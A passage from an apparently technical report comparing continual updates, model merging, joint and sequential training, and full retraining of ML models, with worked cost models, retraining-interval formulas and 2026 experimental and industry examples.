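The paper claims that the merged memory still beats every retrieval method it tested. These methods search the original documents for relevant passages and need no training on them. The claim holds with Gemini 3 Flash, where the best retrieval method reached 26.6%. It fails with the weaker Qwen2.5-32B, where two retrieval methods scored 20.6% and 21.4%, well above the merged memory, so a developer using that model would have done better to skip the merge and search the documents.

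The hours in the table are less certain than their ratios, because another part of the paper gives about 150 GPU-hours for training on both collections together. The table also leaves out generating the questions and answers, which both methods need once per collection and which takes about 200 GPU-hours for the two collections. With these larger figures, two collections take about 350 GPU-hours with merging and 425 with retraining, so merging saves 18% instead of 33%. For ten collections, the ratio of retraining hours to merging hours falls from 5.5 to about 2.9.

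Unlike BAR, MeMo merges weights into a single model of the original size, so serving costs stay the same no matter how many collections the developer adds. But conflicts between the merged weights reduce accuracy.

### What merging saves and what it gives up

Like plain continual training, merging avoids retraining on every earlier subject. It also lets the developer adjust the balance between old and new skills without a training run for each attempt. For the company with a new subject each month, training separate copies and merging them would take 12 units by December, the same as updating one model in sequence, compared with 78 units for full retraining.

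In return, the company gives up training on the subjects together, which would let the model adjust what it learns about each subject to fit the others. With simple averaging, the model might retain little knowledge of any of the twelve subjects, since MeMo's accuracy fell sharply after merging only two. Keeping a separate expert for each subject would preserve more of that knowledge, but the company's model would grow from one billion parameters to about 7.6 billion by December if January's model served as the anchor. Unless the router was trained to use only a few experts at a time, every answer would take more than seven times as much computation.

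The evidence favours merging most for adding a few skills that need little training, such as refusing harmful requests. For these, merging nearly matched retraining while using about a fifth of the compute of a single retraining run. For large bodies of new knowledge, merging also saved training compute but lost much more accuracy.

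## Accuracy of joint and sequential training at equal compute

Joint training needs no more compute than sequential training if it happens once, after the last task, so researchers can give both the same number of steps. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the order of the data and how carefully the researchers set up each run.

### How tasks help and hinder each other

Each step of a joint run moves the shared weights in one direction, which combines what several tasks need. For a small step, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, use this approximation:

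improvement on task k ≈ γ × (gₖ · d)

Here γ is the step size, d is the direction of the step and gₖ is the direction that would improve task k fastest. The dot product multiplies the matching entries of two directions and adds up the results. If d is the sum of all the tasks' directions, task j contributes gₖ · gⱼ to the improvement on task k. Training on task j helps task k when this product is positive, which researchers call transfer, and hurts it when the product is negative, which they call interference.

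The same two tasks can help each other at one point in training and conflict at another. In the two-weight model from the first section, task 1 needs a + b = 2 and task 2 needs a = 2. When both weights are zero, training on either task raises a, so each task helps the other. At a = 1.5 and b = 1, task 1's output is too high, so training on it lowers both weights, while training on task 2 still raises a. The two changes to a cancel, and only b moves, down towards the solution that satisfies both tasks. The conflict is useful here because training on task 2 alone would never lower b. Conflict does lasting harm if no setting of the weights satisfies both tasks, or if training stops before it finds one.

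How strongly tasks affect each other also depends on which parts of the network they share. *FLAME* (Han, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) presents a mixture-of-experts network for nine healthcare tasks. Predicting deaths might use vital signs and clinical notes, while predicting the length of a hospital stay might add heart recordings and scans. Each type of input has its own router, which sends it to a few experts from a common pool. Two tasks that use clinical notes therefore train the same router and tend to use the same experts. Tasks with no input types in common affect each other only when their routers send inputs to the same expert.

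By that logic, tasks with unlike inputs have the least to gain from joint training, and they can still lose accuracy if they compete for an expert. Han, Chaudhari and colleagues suggest using the overlap in experts to decide which tasks to train together. But overlap alone doesn't show that tasks help each other, since conflicting tasks can also share an expert.

### Five robot tasks in 24,000 steps

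*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares joint and sequential training on real robot arms. The researchers used π0.5, a model with about 2.7 billion parameters that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They trained it on five tasks for one arm and, separately, on five tasks for two arms, such as folding a T-shirt.

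The joint run took 24,000 steps and gave every task an equal share of each batch. The sequential run with replay took 4,000 steps on the first task and 5,000 on each of the other four, also 24,000 in total. About 1,000 of each 5,000 steps used stored demonstrations. For the one-armed tasks, the store held 100 of the 2,500 demonstrations. A third run trained for 4,000 steps on each task without replay, or 20,000 in total. Every step processed 128 examples and updated the whole model, so runs with the same number of steps used the same compute.

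The scores below give partial credit, so they are not success rates. The button task, for example, gives one point for lining up with the button, one for coming within three centimetres of it and one for pressing it.

| Task | Trained alone | Joint | Sequential, no replay | Sequential, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100.0 | 97.5 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Hang cup | 97.5 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
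| Press button | 100.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Fold towel | 52.0 | 92.0 | 32.0 | 96.0 |
| Push box | 85.0 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Average, one arm | 86.9 | 82.6 | 31.4 | 97.2 |
| Average, two arms | 88.0 | 83.2 | 38.3 | 97.2 |

Without replay, the robot forgot most of what it had learned before the last task, but with replay it scored about 14 points higher than the joint model in both groups.

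Most of the gap in the one-armed group comes from the button task. Without it, the joint model averages 94.9 and the replay model 96.5. The scores are consistent with about ten trials per task, so a difference that small means little. The two-armed result is more convincing because the replay model scores higher on all five tasks, by 7 to 23 points.

The joint run seems to show both transfer and interference. When the model also trained on the other tasks, the towel score rose from 52 to 92, but the button score fell from 100 to 33. Each task received the equivalent of 4,800 steps in the joint run and 4,000 when trained alone, so the extra steps probably explain little of the rise in the towel score.

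Extra training steps don't explain replay's lead either. Including replayed examples, the sequential run trained on the first task for about 6,080 steps and on the last for only 4,000. Yet on the last two-armed task, packing a bag, the model scored 96.7 with replay and 86.7 with joint training.

Zhu and colleagues blame conflicting gradients in the joint run, but they didn't measure them. Tuning is another possible cause. For the sequential runs, they tried three store sizes, four shares of replay and three ways of scaling the arm movements, but they report no such search for the joint run. They list a 4,000-step learning-rate schedule for all experiments and don't say whether they lengthened it for the joint run. If they didn't, the learning rate would have been at its lowest for most of that run's 24,000 steps. Each run also used only one random seed. The joint score is clearly not an upper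 bound, but a better-tuned joint run might have matched replay.

An owner who wanted a joint model after every task would also have paid much more. On the same step schedule, the five runs would take

4,000 + 9,000 + 14,000 + 19,000 + 24,000 = 70,000 steps

This is 2.9 times as many steps as the sequential run, which produces an up-to-date model after every task. For ten tasks on the same schedule, repeated joint training would take 265,000 steps, 5.4 times the 49,000 that replay would take.

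Zhu and colleagues trained one model on all ten tasks, alternating between one-armed and two-armed tasks. The usual 20% share of replay no longer protected the two-armed tasks. They suggest that training on one arm taught the model to suppress the movements of the other. Raising the share to 30% and replaying two-armed examples twice as often cut the average loss on earlier tasks to 2.7 points. The right amount of replay thus depends on which tasks arrive, which a developer may not know in advance. Zhu and colleagues give no score for joint training on this longer sequence.

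### Reasoning puzzles and the weakest task

Joint training did better in a comparison by Ramesh and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to teach a three-billion-parameter language model to solve puzzles. The model wrote several answers to each puzzle, a program checked them, and training made the better answers more likely. The nine tasks were easy, medium and hard versions of three kinds of puzzle: Countdown (combining numbers to reach a target), Zebra (logic puzzles) and ARC (finding the rule behind a pattern).

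The joint method, MT-GRPO, reached 46.3% accuracy on its weakest task after 720 steps. In four sequential runs used for comparison, the model trained on each kind of puzzle for 240 steps in turn. These runs covered two task orders with each of two standard algorithms, GRPO and DAPO. The best of them reached 41.1% on its weakest task.

Mixing the tasks was not enough to produce this advantage. If all the answers to a puzzle earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that puzzle. This happened much more often with ARC than with Zebra, so a mixture with equal numbers of each gave ARC too little effective training. MT-GRPO draws new puzzles until each task has close to its intended share of useful ones. It also gives more weight to tasks with a low value of

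sₖ = Iₖ + λ × Jₖ

where Iₖ is the task's latest improvement, Jₖ is its current reward, and λ sets how much weak performance counts. Joint training with DAPO and equal weights scored about 6 points lower than MT-GRPO on the weakest task, roughly level with the best sequential run. With GRPO and equal weights, it scored about 16 points lower, well below the best sequential run.

The comparison also favoured MT-GRPO in other ways. Ramesh and colleagues tried four values of λ, and the one that gave 46.3% lowered the average accuracy over all nine tasks. The sequential runs had no replay, although they clearly forgot earlier puzzles. MT-GRPO also used slightly more compute for the same number of steps. In a smaller experiment with three tasks, drawing extra puzzles made each of its steps take about 10% longer than a step of DAPO.

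The robot researchers tuned the sequential side and the puzzle researchers tuned the joint side. In both cases, the side with more tuning won.

### Agents that operate screens

Yao, Huang and colleagues (*CGL*, 2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to operate Android apps. Given a screenshot and an instruction, the model chooses the next action, such as a tap or swipe. The apps arrived in seven groups, from shopping to entertainment. The table shows the share of correct steps, averaged over the groups.

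| Training method | Joint | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, copying correct actions | 83.48% | 76.90% |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | 82.41% | 81.53% |
| CGL, combining the two | – | 82.33% |

Joint training scored 6.6 percentage points higher than sequential training with supervised learning, but only 0.9 points higher with reinforcement learning, which caused much less forgetting. Replaying 5% of the old data raised the sequential supervised score to 79.80%.

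CGL keeps no old data. It relies mainly on reinforcement learning and adds a supervised example when none of the model's attempts earns the full reward. If the supervised gradient g_S conflicts with the reinforcement-learning gradient g_R, CGL removes the conflicting part:

g_S′ = g_S − [(g_S · g_R)/(g_R · g_R)] × g_R

The dot product of g_S′ and g_R is zero, so a small supervised step no longer undoes the reinforcement-learning step. But both gradients come from the current group of apps, so the correction protects old skills only indirectly, through reinforcement learning's tendency to preserve them.

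With the groups in a different order, CGL reached 82.61%, slightly above joint reinforcement learning, but it never reached the supervised joint score. The gap is small for single steps and larger for whole jobs, because an agent completes a job only if every step is right. CGL completed 38.0% of test jobs, compared with 41.7% for the supervised joint model. Five independent steps at the two methods' step accuracies would all be right 37.8% and 40.5% of the time, so the small differences per step account for most of the gap. One of the paper's tables labels the step accuracies as whole-job accuracies, which makes CGL look closer to joint training than it was.

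Yao and colleagues don't report a comparison at equal compute. CGL generates eight answers for each training example, so it probably took more compute than the supervised joint run. An owner who could wait for all seven groups to arrive would have got a better agent from joint supervised training.

### Joint models that lost to sequential ones

In *TRACE*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five language models on mathematics, medical questions and computer code. The joint runs trained on a mix of all three subjects, and the sequential runs trained on them one at a time, in the order listed. Each run with full updates made three passes over its data, so joint and sequential training processed the same examples equally often. The table gives the average score on three benchmarks.

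| Model | Joint, all weights | Sequential, all weights | Sequential, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 38.16 | 38.41 | 40.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29.19 | 26.34 | 21.55 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.33 | 27.47 | 46.33 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.82 | 41.56 | 62.34 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.08 | 64.35 | 62.40 |

Sequential training with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, was more accurate than joint training on three of the five models, including by more than 15 points on Qwen2.5. But the joint runs trained all the weights, and the paper has no joint run with LoRA, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data order. When both methods trained all the weights, joint training was more accurate on four models and a quarter of a point less accurate on the fifth.

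Changing all the weights seems to have caused much of the damage. In a sequential test on Llama 3, the average score was 58.1 when training changed a selected 5% of the weights, 51.9 with 20%, 32.6 with half and 27.5 with all of them. Qwen2.5 solved 74.9% of school mathematics problems after sequential LoRA training and 38.0% after joint training. Sequential training of all the weights did even worse, at 26.0%, though interference from the other subjects could also have lowered the joint score. The paper doesn't give the learning rate for training all the weights, which may have been too high. A joint run with LoRA, or with only 5% of the weights, would be a much stronger baseline.

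The TRACE method uses a short trial run on each subject to find that 5%, then freezes the rest. One version averaged 75.4 on Qwen2.5, far above every baseline, but it picks weights by comparing the trial runs of all the subjects, so it needs all the data before the sequence begins. The other version picks weights using one subject at a time, and its average on Llama 3 ranged from 53.0 to 62.3 depending on the order of the subjects, a source of variation that joint training doesn't have.

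Bhat, Dehkharghani and Erdem (2026), in *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning*, also report better results from sequential training. They used LoRA to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to label 4,243 Reddit posts by mental health problem, emotion, and sentiment (positive or negative). They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. Training on mental health problems first gave the best F1 for that task, 0.762. Training on emotions first gave the best F1 for emotions, 0.605, and for sentiment, 0.946. These best scores come from two different models, so anyone using one of them for all three tasks would have to accept a lower score on at least one.

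Bhat and colleagues attribute the joint model's failure to interference and "generative format collapse", which suggests that its answers stopped following the required format. A badly formatted answer can count as wrong even if the model has learned the right label. Restricting the output to the allowed labels might fix the formatting without changing the order of training. They limit their claim to the joint configuration they tested. They also cite work by Pathak and colleagues, in which a network trained jointly on mental health disorders, emotions and sentiment did better than networks trained on only one or two of them.

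Two earlier comparisons also favour joint training, and they trained the joint and sequential models under more similar conditions. In the BAR experiments, training on all subjects together beat training on one subject at a time. In *TiC-LM*, the retrained model did better on older web pages than the sequentially trained model when both had seen the same number of tokens.

### When the two solutions differ

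A model with a single weight w illustrates the solution each method converges to. Suppose task 1 has the error (w − w₁)² and task 2 has the error (w − w₂)², where w₁ and w₂ are a distance D apart. Sequential training without replay ends at w₂, where the total error is D², all of it on task 1. Joint training ends halfway between w₁ and w₂, where the error is D²/4 on each task and D²/2 in total.

If a share r of the second task's training is replay, the weight settles at

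w = r × w₁ + (1 − r) × w₂

and the total error is [r² + (1 − r)²] × D². With 20% replay, this is 0.68 × D². Replay therefore reaches the joint solution for a different mixture, one that favours the new task. With half old and half new data, it reaches the equal-weight joint solution exactly. This assumes that training runs until the weight stops changing and that the stored examples represent the old task well.

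All three methods give the same answer if the two tasks need the same value of w. In a model with many weights, they can also agree when the tasks place different requirements on the weights. For example, training a linear model on one task leaves its outputs for the other unchanged if the tasks' inputs have no directions in common. The two-weight model falls between these cases because its tasks have a common solution but their inputs overlap.

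Large networks may have room to keep tasks separate. In *FLAME*, over 90% of an expert's measured effect came from fewer than 20 directions in its inputs, even though its weights could respond to many more. For each new task, the method adds to every expert a correction that starts at zero, then compresses it into a few directions. It freezes all earlier corrections, and each task uses only those that existed when the model learned it. Later training therefore cannot change the answers on old tasks, even to improve them.

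Under this theory, a sequential model can beat a joint one in two ways. The joint optimum has, by definition, the lowest average training error that any setting of the weights can reach, so a sequential model can have a lower average training error only if the joint run stopped short of that optimum. A sequential model can also do better on new examples, because the order of the data affects which of many solutions with similar training error the network finds. Either could explain the robot result. Longer joint runs and a search over learning rates would help to distinguish them.

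The joint optimum also depends on how the owner weights the tasks. In an equal average, a large gain on one task can offset a failure on another. Ramesh and colleagues instead start from the goal of maximising the average reward while keeping the difference between any two tasks within a limit ε. A sequential model could beat the usual joint model by one of these standards and do worse by the other.

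### Tasks whose right answers change

Using the joint solution as the target assumes that the answers in old data are still correct. If the correct answers change over time, a model that fits all periods equally well may be wrong on current data.

Suppose the ideal value of a single weight rises by δ every month. Each month's data give an estimate of that month's value, with a random error of variance σ². After T months, joint training with equal weights averages all the estimates. The averaging reduces the random error, but the result lags behind the current value by (T − 1) × δ/2. Its expected squared error in the latest month is

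(T − 1)² × δ²/4 + σ²/T

A model trained only on the latest month has an expected squared error of σ². The joint model is therefore better only if

δ < 2σ/√(T(T − 1))

The limit is about 0.17σ per month after 12 months and 0.02σ after 100, so even a slow change eventually makes equal weighting the worse choice. A method between the two may be best. With δ = 0.1σ and 12 months of data, the expected squared error is σ² for the latest month alone, 0.39σ² for all the data and 0.23σ² for the last six months.

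The renovated houses in Raisch and colleagues' experiments were one such case. In these cases, a sequential model may be more useful than the joint model even if it scores lower on old data.

The argument doesn't apply to tasks that remain in use, such as reading the language-model company's old contracts. If a new law changes how to read contracts signed after a certain date, the company can include the date in each training example. A joint model can then learn both rules, whereas a model trained only on the latest contracts may apply the new rule to old contracts.

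## When retraining on everything is worth its price

Full retraining is worth its price if the better answers it produces are worth more than the extra training. Let R be the cost of retraining on all the data so far and C the cost of a cheaper update. Retraining pays if

Δa × v × U > R − C

Here Δa is the gain in accuracy over the updated model, v is the value of one additional correct answer, and U is the number of questions users ask before the next update.

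The language-model company spends about $450 on processor time to train on one month's text. In December, full retraining costs 12 × $450 = $5,400, while an update that replays 2 billion old tokens costs 1.2 × $450 = $540, a difference of $4,860. Suppose the retrained model answers two more questions in a hundred correctly, and each extra correct answer is worth five cents. Retraining then adds a tenth of a cent of value per question, so it pays if users ask more than 4.86 million questions before the next update, or about 157,000 a day.

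This threshold rises as data accumulate. After five years of monthly subjects, the extra cost is $26,460 and the threshold is about 26 million questions a month. But part of the gain may outlast the month if later updates start from the retrained model. If the two-point gain lasted three months, the December threshold would fall to 1.62 million questions a month.

Retraining on everything can also cost more and produce a worse model, as in the robot experiments by Zhu and colleagues, where replay scored higher than their joint training recipe.

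### Training compared with serving

Training takes about 6 × N operations per token and answering users takes about 2 × N, so training on D tokens uses as much compute as serving 3 × D tokens, whatever the model's size. In December, full retraining processes 108 billion more tokens than the update with replay. That extra training uses as much compute as serving 324 billion tokens, or 162 million conversations of 2,000 tokens each.

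| Conversations a day | Tokens served in 30 days | Extra training, relative to serving compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60 billion | 5.4 times |
| 10 million | 600 billion | 54% |
| 100 million | 6 trillion | 5.4% |
| 1 billion | 60 trillion | 0.5% |

An owner who keeps a service running presumably values its answers at least as much as they cost to produce. With 100 million conversations a day, monthly retraining is worth its cost if it raises the value of those answers by more than 5.4% of the serving bill. With a million a day, it would have to raise their value by more than five times the serving bill. Retraining is therefore a minor expense only for a heavily used model, and how heavy the use must be depends on how much data the retraining covers.

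R includes more than processor time. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) also counts the staff who clean the data and deploy the model, and the risk of releasing a new one. An expense that comes with every new model, however the owner trains it, appears in both R and C and cancels out of the break-even rule, but it still affects how often the owner should release a new model.

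### The best retraining interval

Suppose the company relies on full retraining alone, and each subject missing from the model costs it s dollars a month in lost value. If it retrains every k months, the monthly loss climbs from zero to about s × k and averages half of that. The average monthly cost is

R/k + s × k/2

The first term falls as k grows and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when its derivative, −R/k² + s/2, is zero, which gives

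k = √(2R/s)

With R at its December level of $5,400 and s at $300, the best interval is √36 = 6 months. The table shows what other intervals would cost if R stayed the same. It counts missing subjects month by month, so an interval of k months leaves (k − 1)/2 subjects missing on average.

| Interval | Retraining, per month | Lost value, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $5,400 | $0 | $5,400 |
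| 3 months | $1,800 | $300 | $2,100 |
| 6 months | $900 | $750 | $1,650 |
| 12 months | $450 | $1,650 | $2,100 |
| 24 months | $225 | $3,450 | $3,675 |

An interval half or twice as long as the best one raises the total by about a quarter. Since the best interval depends on the square root of s, the company can misjudge s by up to a factor of four without raising the total by more than about a quarter.

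The cost of a retraining run, R, grows with the data, so the best interval between runs grows too, doubling when the data quadruples. After 48 months of text, a run costs $21,600 and the best interval is 12 months.

The cumulative cost then grows more slowly than it does with any fixed interval. If a run on t subjects costs c × t, the average monthly spending on retraining is

R/k = √(R × s/2) = √(c × s × t/2)

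Adding this up over T months gives approximately

(2/3) × √(c × s/2) × T^1.5

With c at $450 and s at $300, this is about 0.385 × T^1.5 units of one month's training. A hundred subjects take about 385 units, compared with 5,050 for retraining every month, and a thousand take about 12,200, compared with 500,500. Lost value adds about the same amount, because the two terms are equal at the best interval.

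The exponent of 1.5 depends on s staying constant. If the number of users grows in proportion to the data, the loss from each missing subject does too. R/s then stays the same, the best interval stops growing, and the cumulative cost becomes quadratic again, although the company also has more users to pay for it.

Continual updates between retrainings would reduce s, because the model would have had some training on every subject. If they cut s to a ninth of its value, the best interval would triple, from 6 months to 18. The company would also have to pay about $540 for each update with replay.

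Zanotti found that retraining less often hardly affected accuracy in retail forecasting, so s is close to zero there. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* reports that the forecasts also stayed stable, changing little from one to the next. Frequent retraining can therefore also cause problems for a shop that plans its orders weeks ahead, if each new model changes the plan.

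### Rules that use measured errors

An owner rarely knows s in advance, so several researchers have proposed rules that estimate the loss while the model is in use. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) describes an early one by Žliobaitė and colleagues, who recommend updating the model when the performance gain exceeds the cost of the resources. This is the break-even rule, but Žliobaitė and colleagues applied it only to past data.

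Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's own rule, CARA, takes account of what users ask. In their example, an estate agent's model predicts house prices, and most customers ask about mansions. If only the prices of studio apartments change, retraining would hardly improve the answers these customers receive. CARA therefore gives more weight to errors on examples that resemble the users' questions. For a question q, the expected loss is

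ψ(q) = (1/n) × Σ sim(q, x) × ℓ(x)

The sum runs over the n examples in the latest batch of data, ℓ(x) is the model's error on example x, and sim(q, x) is its similarity to the question. CARA then subtracts the same quantity computed on the data the model was last trained on. If users start asking harder questions but the data stay the same, the difference is zero, which gives CARA no reason to retrain.

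One version of CARA retrains when this loss passes a threshold, another when the loss accumulated since the last training passes a threshold, and a third at a fixed interval. Each version chooses its threshold or interval by testing on past data. The accumulated version is closely related to the square-root formula. If the monthly loss grows by s each month, the accumulated loss after k months is s × k²/2, which reaches the price of a run, R, when k = √(2R/s). An owner could therefore add up the measured losses and retrain when the total reaches R, without estimating s beforehand.

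On real datasets, CARA was more accurate than methods that retrain whenever they detect a change in the data, and it retrained less often.

Regol and colleagues minimise a similar total:

α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods)

with α = c/(e × N), where c is the cost of a retraining, e the cost of an error and N the number of predictions per period. Retraining pays within one period if it lowers the error rate by more than α. If c is the company's extra cost of $4,860, e is five cents and N is 4.86 million questions, α is 0.02, the same two-point gain as in the break-even example.

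The method fits a simple regression to the performance of a few earlier models on later data, then uses it to forecast the accuracy of the current model and of future models. It then compares the cost of retraining with the cost of waiting, using a pessimistic estimate that the true cost should exceed only 5% of the time.

Regol and colleagues tested it on five real datasets and two artificial ones. In the electricity dataset, the model predicts whether prices in New South Wales will rise or fall. Judging by the costs in the table, each test seems to have covered eight periods. The ADWIN method retrains when it detects a change in the data.

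| | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Accuracy | Total cost | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0 | 65% | 2.78 | 0.3 | 66% | 2.73 |
| Regol and colleagues | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0 | 66% | 2.68 | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 |

With α at 0.9, even a retraining at the start would have to lower the error rate by more than 11 percentage points in all eight periods to be worthwhile, so the best schedule includes no retraining. With α at 0.1, frequent retraining is worthwhile. The new method adjusted to both settings, but with α at 0.1 it still retrained less than half as often as it should have.

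In the paper's results, the new method had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, although the paper claims the best trade-off on all seven. CARA did slightly better on the seventh, predicting flight delays. The new method's cost was 18% below the next best on wildlife photographs, 8% below on an artificial dataset, 5% below on electricity prices and less than half a percent below on the other three.

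The paper also proves an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the best schedule:

r ≤ T − √(α/L)

Here T is the number of periods and L is the largest difference in error rate between models trained on successive datasets. If α is 1 and L is 0.01, the best schedule for 12 periods has at most two retrainings. For 100 periods the limit is 90, while the square-root formula gives an interval of about 14 periods, or seven retrainings. The limit can rule out retraining over a short horizon but is too loose to help much over a long one.

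These experiments mostly used small models, such as sets of decision trees, and assumed that every retraining costs the same. The rule works for any new model, whether the owner trains it from scratch or fine-tunes the old one. It helps an owner decide when to replace a model, but the choice between full retraining and a continual update still depends on the difference in accuracy.

### When better algorithms make retraining cheaper

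The cumulative totals so far assume that training on the same data always takes the same compute. But researchers keep finding ways to reach a given result with less. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year and the data grow by one equal batch a year, the retraining in year t costs t/g^(t−1) times as much as the first run. The total can never exceed

1 + 2/g + 3/g² + 4/g³ + … = 1/(1 − 1/g)²

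*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that g is about 6 for language models. If progress continues at that rate, the whole series of runs takes at most 36/25 = 1.44 times the compute of the first run, however many years it lasts. The tenfold increase in data by year ten is small compared with the roughly ten-million-fold fall in the compute needed.

Updating the old model keeps taking less compute than full retraining only if the updates can also use the new algorithms. The compute per update then falls at the same rate, and all the updates together take at most 1.2 times the compute of the first run. Without the new algorithms, every update takes as much compute as the first run, and full retraining soon takes less.

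| Yearly fall in compute for the same result | Ten yearly retrainings, in first runs | Retraining costs less than an update with the original algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | Never |
| 1.7 times | 5.7 | From year 4 |
| 3 times | 2.2 | From year 2 |
| 6 times | 1.4 | From year 2 |

The 1.7 comes from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. The 3 is an earlier estimate for language models, cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). That paper also reports that the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. At that rate, cheaper hardware alone would keep the total dollar cost below 19 times that of the first run, but it makes updates cheaper as well.

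Frequent retraining benefits less, because a sixfold yearly improvement is only about 1.16-fold per month. The company's twelve monthly retrainings would take 29 units instead of 78, which is still more than twice the 12 units for updates with the original algorithms. A single retraining would take fewer units than such an update only from month 22 onward, and only if the company adopted new algorithms every month.

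### How far to trust the sixfold estimate

Ho and colleagues first combined 1,324 test results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within a family that share the same training recipe. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

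Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. They give yearly factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50. Another calculation follows the models with the best algorithms for their time instead of the most capable ones, and gives a factor of 9.

Most of this uncertainty has little effect on the cost of yearly retraining. As the factor rises from 3 to 50, the total falls only from 2.25 to 1.04 times the cost of the first run. The low end of the range matters much more, because a factor of 1 means no improvement, and the total cost then grows quadratically with the number of years.

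The estimate also assumes that improvements help small and large runs equally. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithms help large runs much more, and may do nothing for small runs or even harm them. The company's December run takes about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far less than the runs behind leading models, so its own yearly factor could be well below 6.

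Ho and colleagues' measure of quality includes better training data as well as better algorithms, but a company that retrains on its own archive of contracts and medical notes doesn't benefit from someone else's better web text. If it must also train on every document at least once, it can save compute only by using a smaller model or fewer operations per token.

Figures from Anthropic support the general trend. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents the company's record of pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and credited rapid algorithmic progress. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)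 that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. These figures show how much compute Anthropic used, but not how much an older algorithm would have needed, so they don't confirm a factor of 6.

Kaplan's figures also show that some improvements don't require new pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Radar Digital attributes the gains to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. An owner can apply such an improvement to an existing model, so an old model doesn't lose its cost advantage every time algorithms improve.

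### Cases that still favour retraining

Some improvements can't be added to an existing model. A new architecture may not be able to use the old weights. A new tokenizer splits text into different tokens, so the input and output layers have to learn a new vocabulary. A developer can sometimes copy part of the old model, but otherwise has to train again. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that the software company C3 AI has customised open models for its own programming system, repeating the process over five generations as stronger models appeared. C3 AI had to repeat only the customisation, because other organisations had already paid for the new general pretraining.

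Avoiding full retraining saves little when tasks are few or small. With two equal tasks, full retraining takes three units of training instead of two. Regol and colleagues found that retraining whenever the data changed worked well when retraining required few resources. A small company may also prefer one simple training procedure to a continual method with its own settings to tune.

If a model's owner knows all the tasks in advance and can wait for their data, one joint run takes about as much compute as training on the tasks in sequence. Yao and colleagues got their most accurate agent for Android apps from joint supervised training on all the groups of apps. An owner who needs a model earlier could train on the available data, then retrain once on everything when the last task arrives.

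Legal duties to remove data can also require retraining from scratch. Verwimp and colleagues describe retraining without the deleted records as a simple solution that takes a lot of compute. Model editing, which tries to change only the affected answers, would take less, but they report that it can damage correct knowledge.

A company that has kept a copy of its model from every month can instead return to the copy from before the record arrived and repeat the updates since then without that record. With plain updates, removing a November record in December takes two units of training, while removing a January record takes all twelve, the same as full retraining. This works only if the company still has the other data from those months.

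It is hardest to judge whether full retraining is worthwhile when forgetting must be strictly limited. Kumar and colleagues, who judge a learner by its average performance over the long run, count forgetting as a loss only if the old task comes up again. Full retraining makes sense if old tasks recur and mistakes on them are expensive, as with contracts that stay in force for decades. But it protects only average accuracy on old tasks, because a network trained from new random weights can get different questions wrong. The owner still has to test any answers that must not change.

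### What developers do in 2026

The companies in Lorica's October 2026 account mostly do something between full retraining and a plain update. They continue pretraining an open model on their own data, then fine-tune it or apply reinforcement learning. During this pretraining they usually mix in general text, a form of replay, to preserve the model's other abilities. Cisco trained Llama 3.1 8B on billions of tokens about computer security, and ByteDance added a training phase on online shopping to its model.

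Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, first tried the cheaper method of fine-tuning models with LoRA, but the models' other abilities deteriorated as they improved on the target tasks. It then continued pretraining a Qwen model on a mixture of 200 billion tokens. The final run cost less than $450,000 in compute. At the same price per token, training a model of that size from scratch on 4.2 trillion tokens, about as many as OLMo 2 7B received, would cost up to $9.5 million.

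The whole project cost about $40 million over two years, including staff and infrastructure, so the final run was about 1% of the total. Repeating a run of that size would add little to the budget if the data and tests were ready. The model handles 5–10% of the processing in the company's legal assistant, mostly analyzing large document collections, and models from other developers handle the rest.

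It is harder to find out how often the largest developers retrain from random weights. IT之家 notes that they usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Even Anthropic has disclosed only an upper limit for most of its models, which isn't enough to tell how often it retrains this way.
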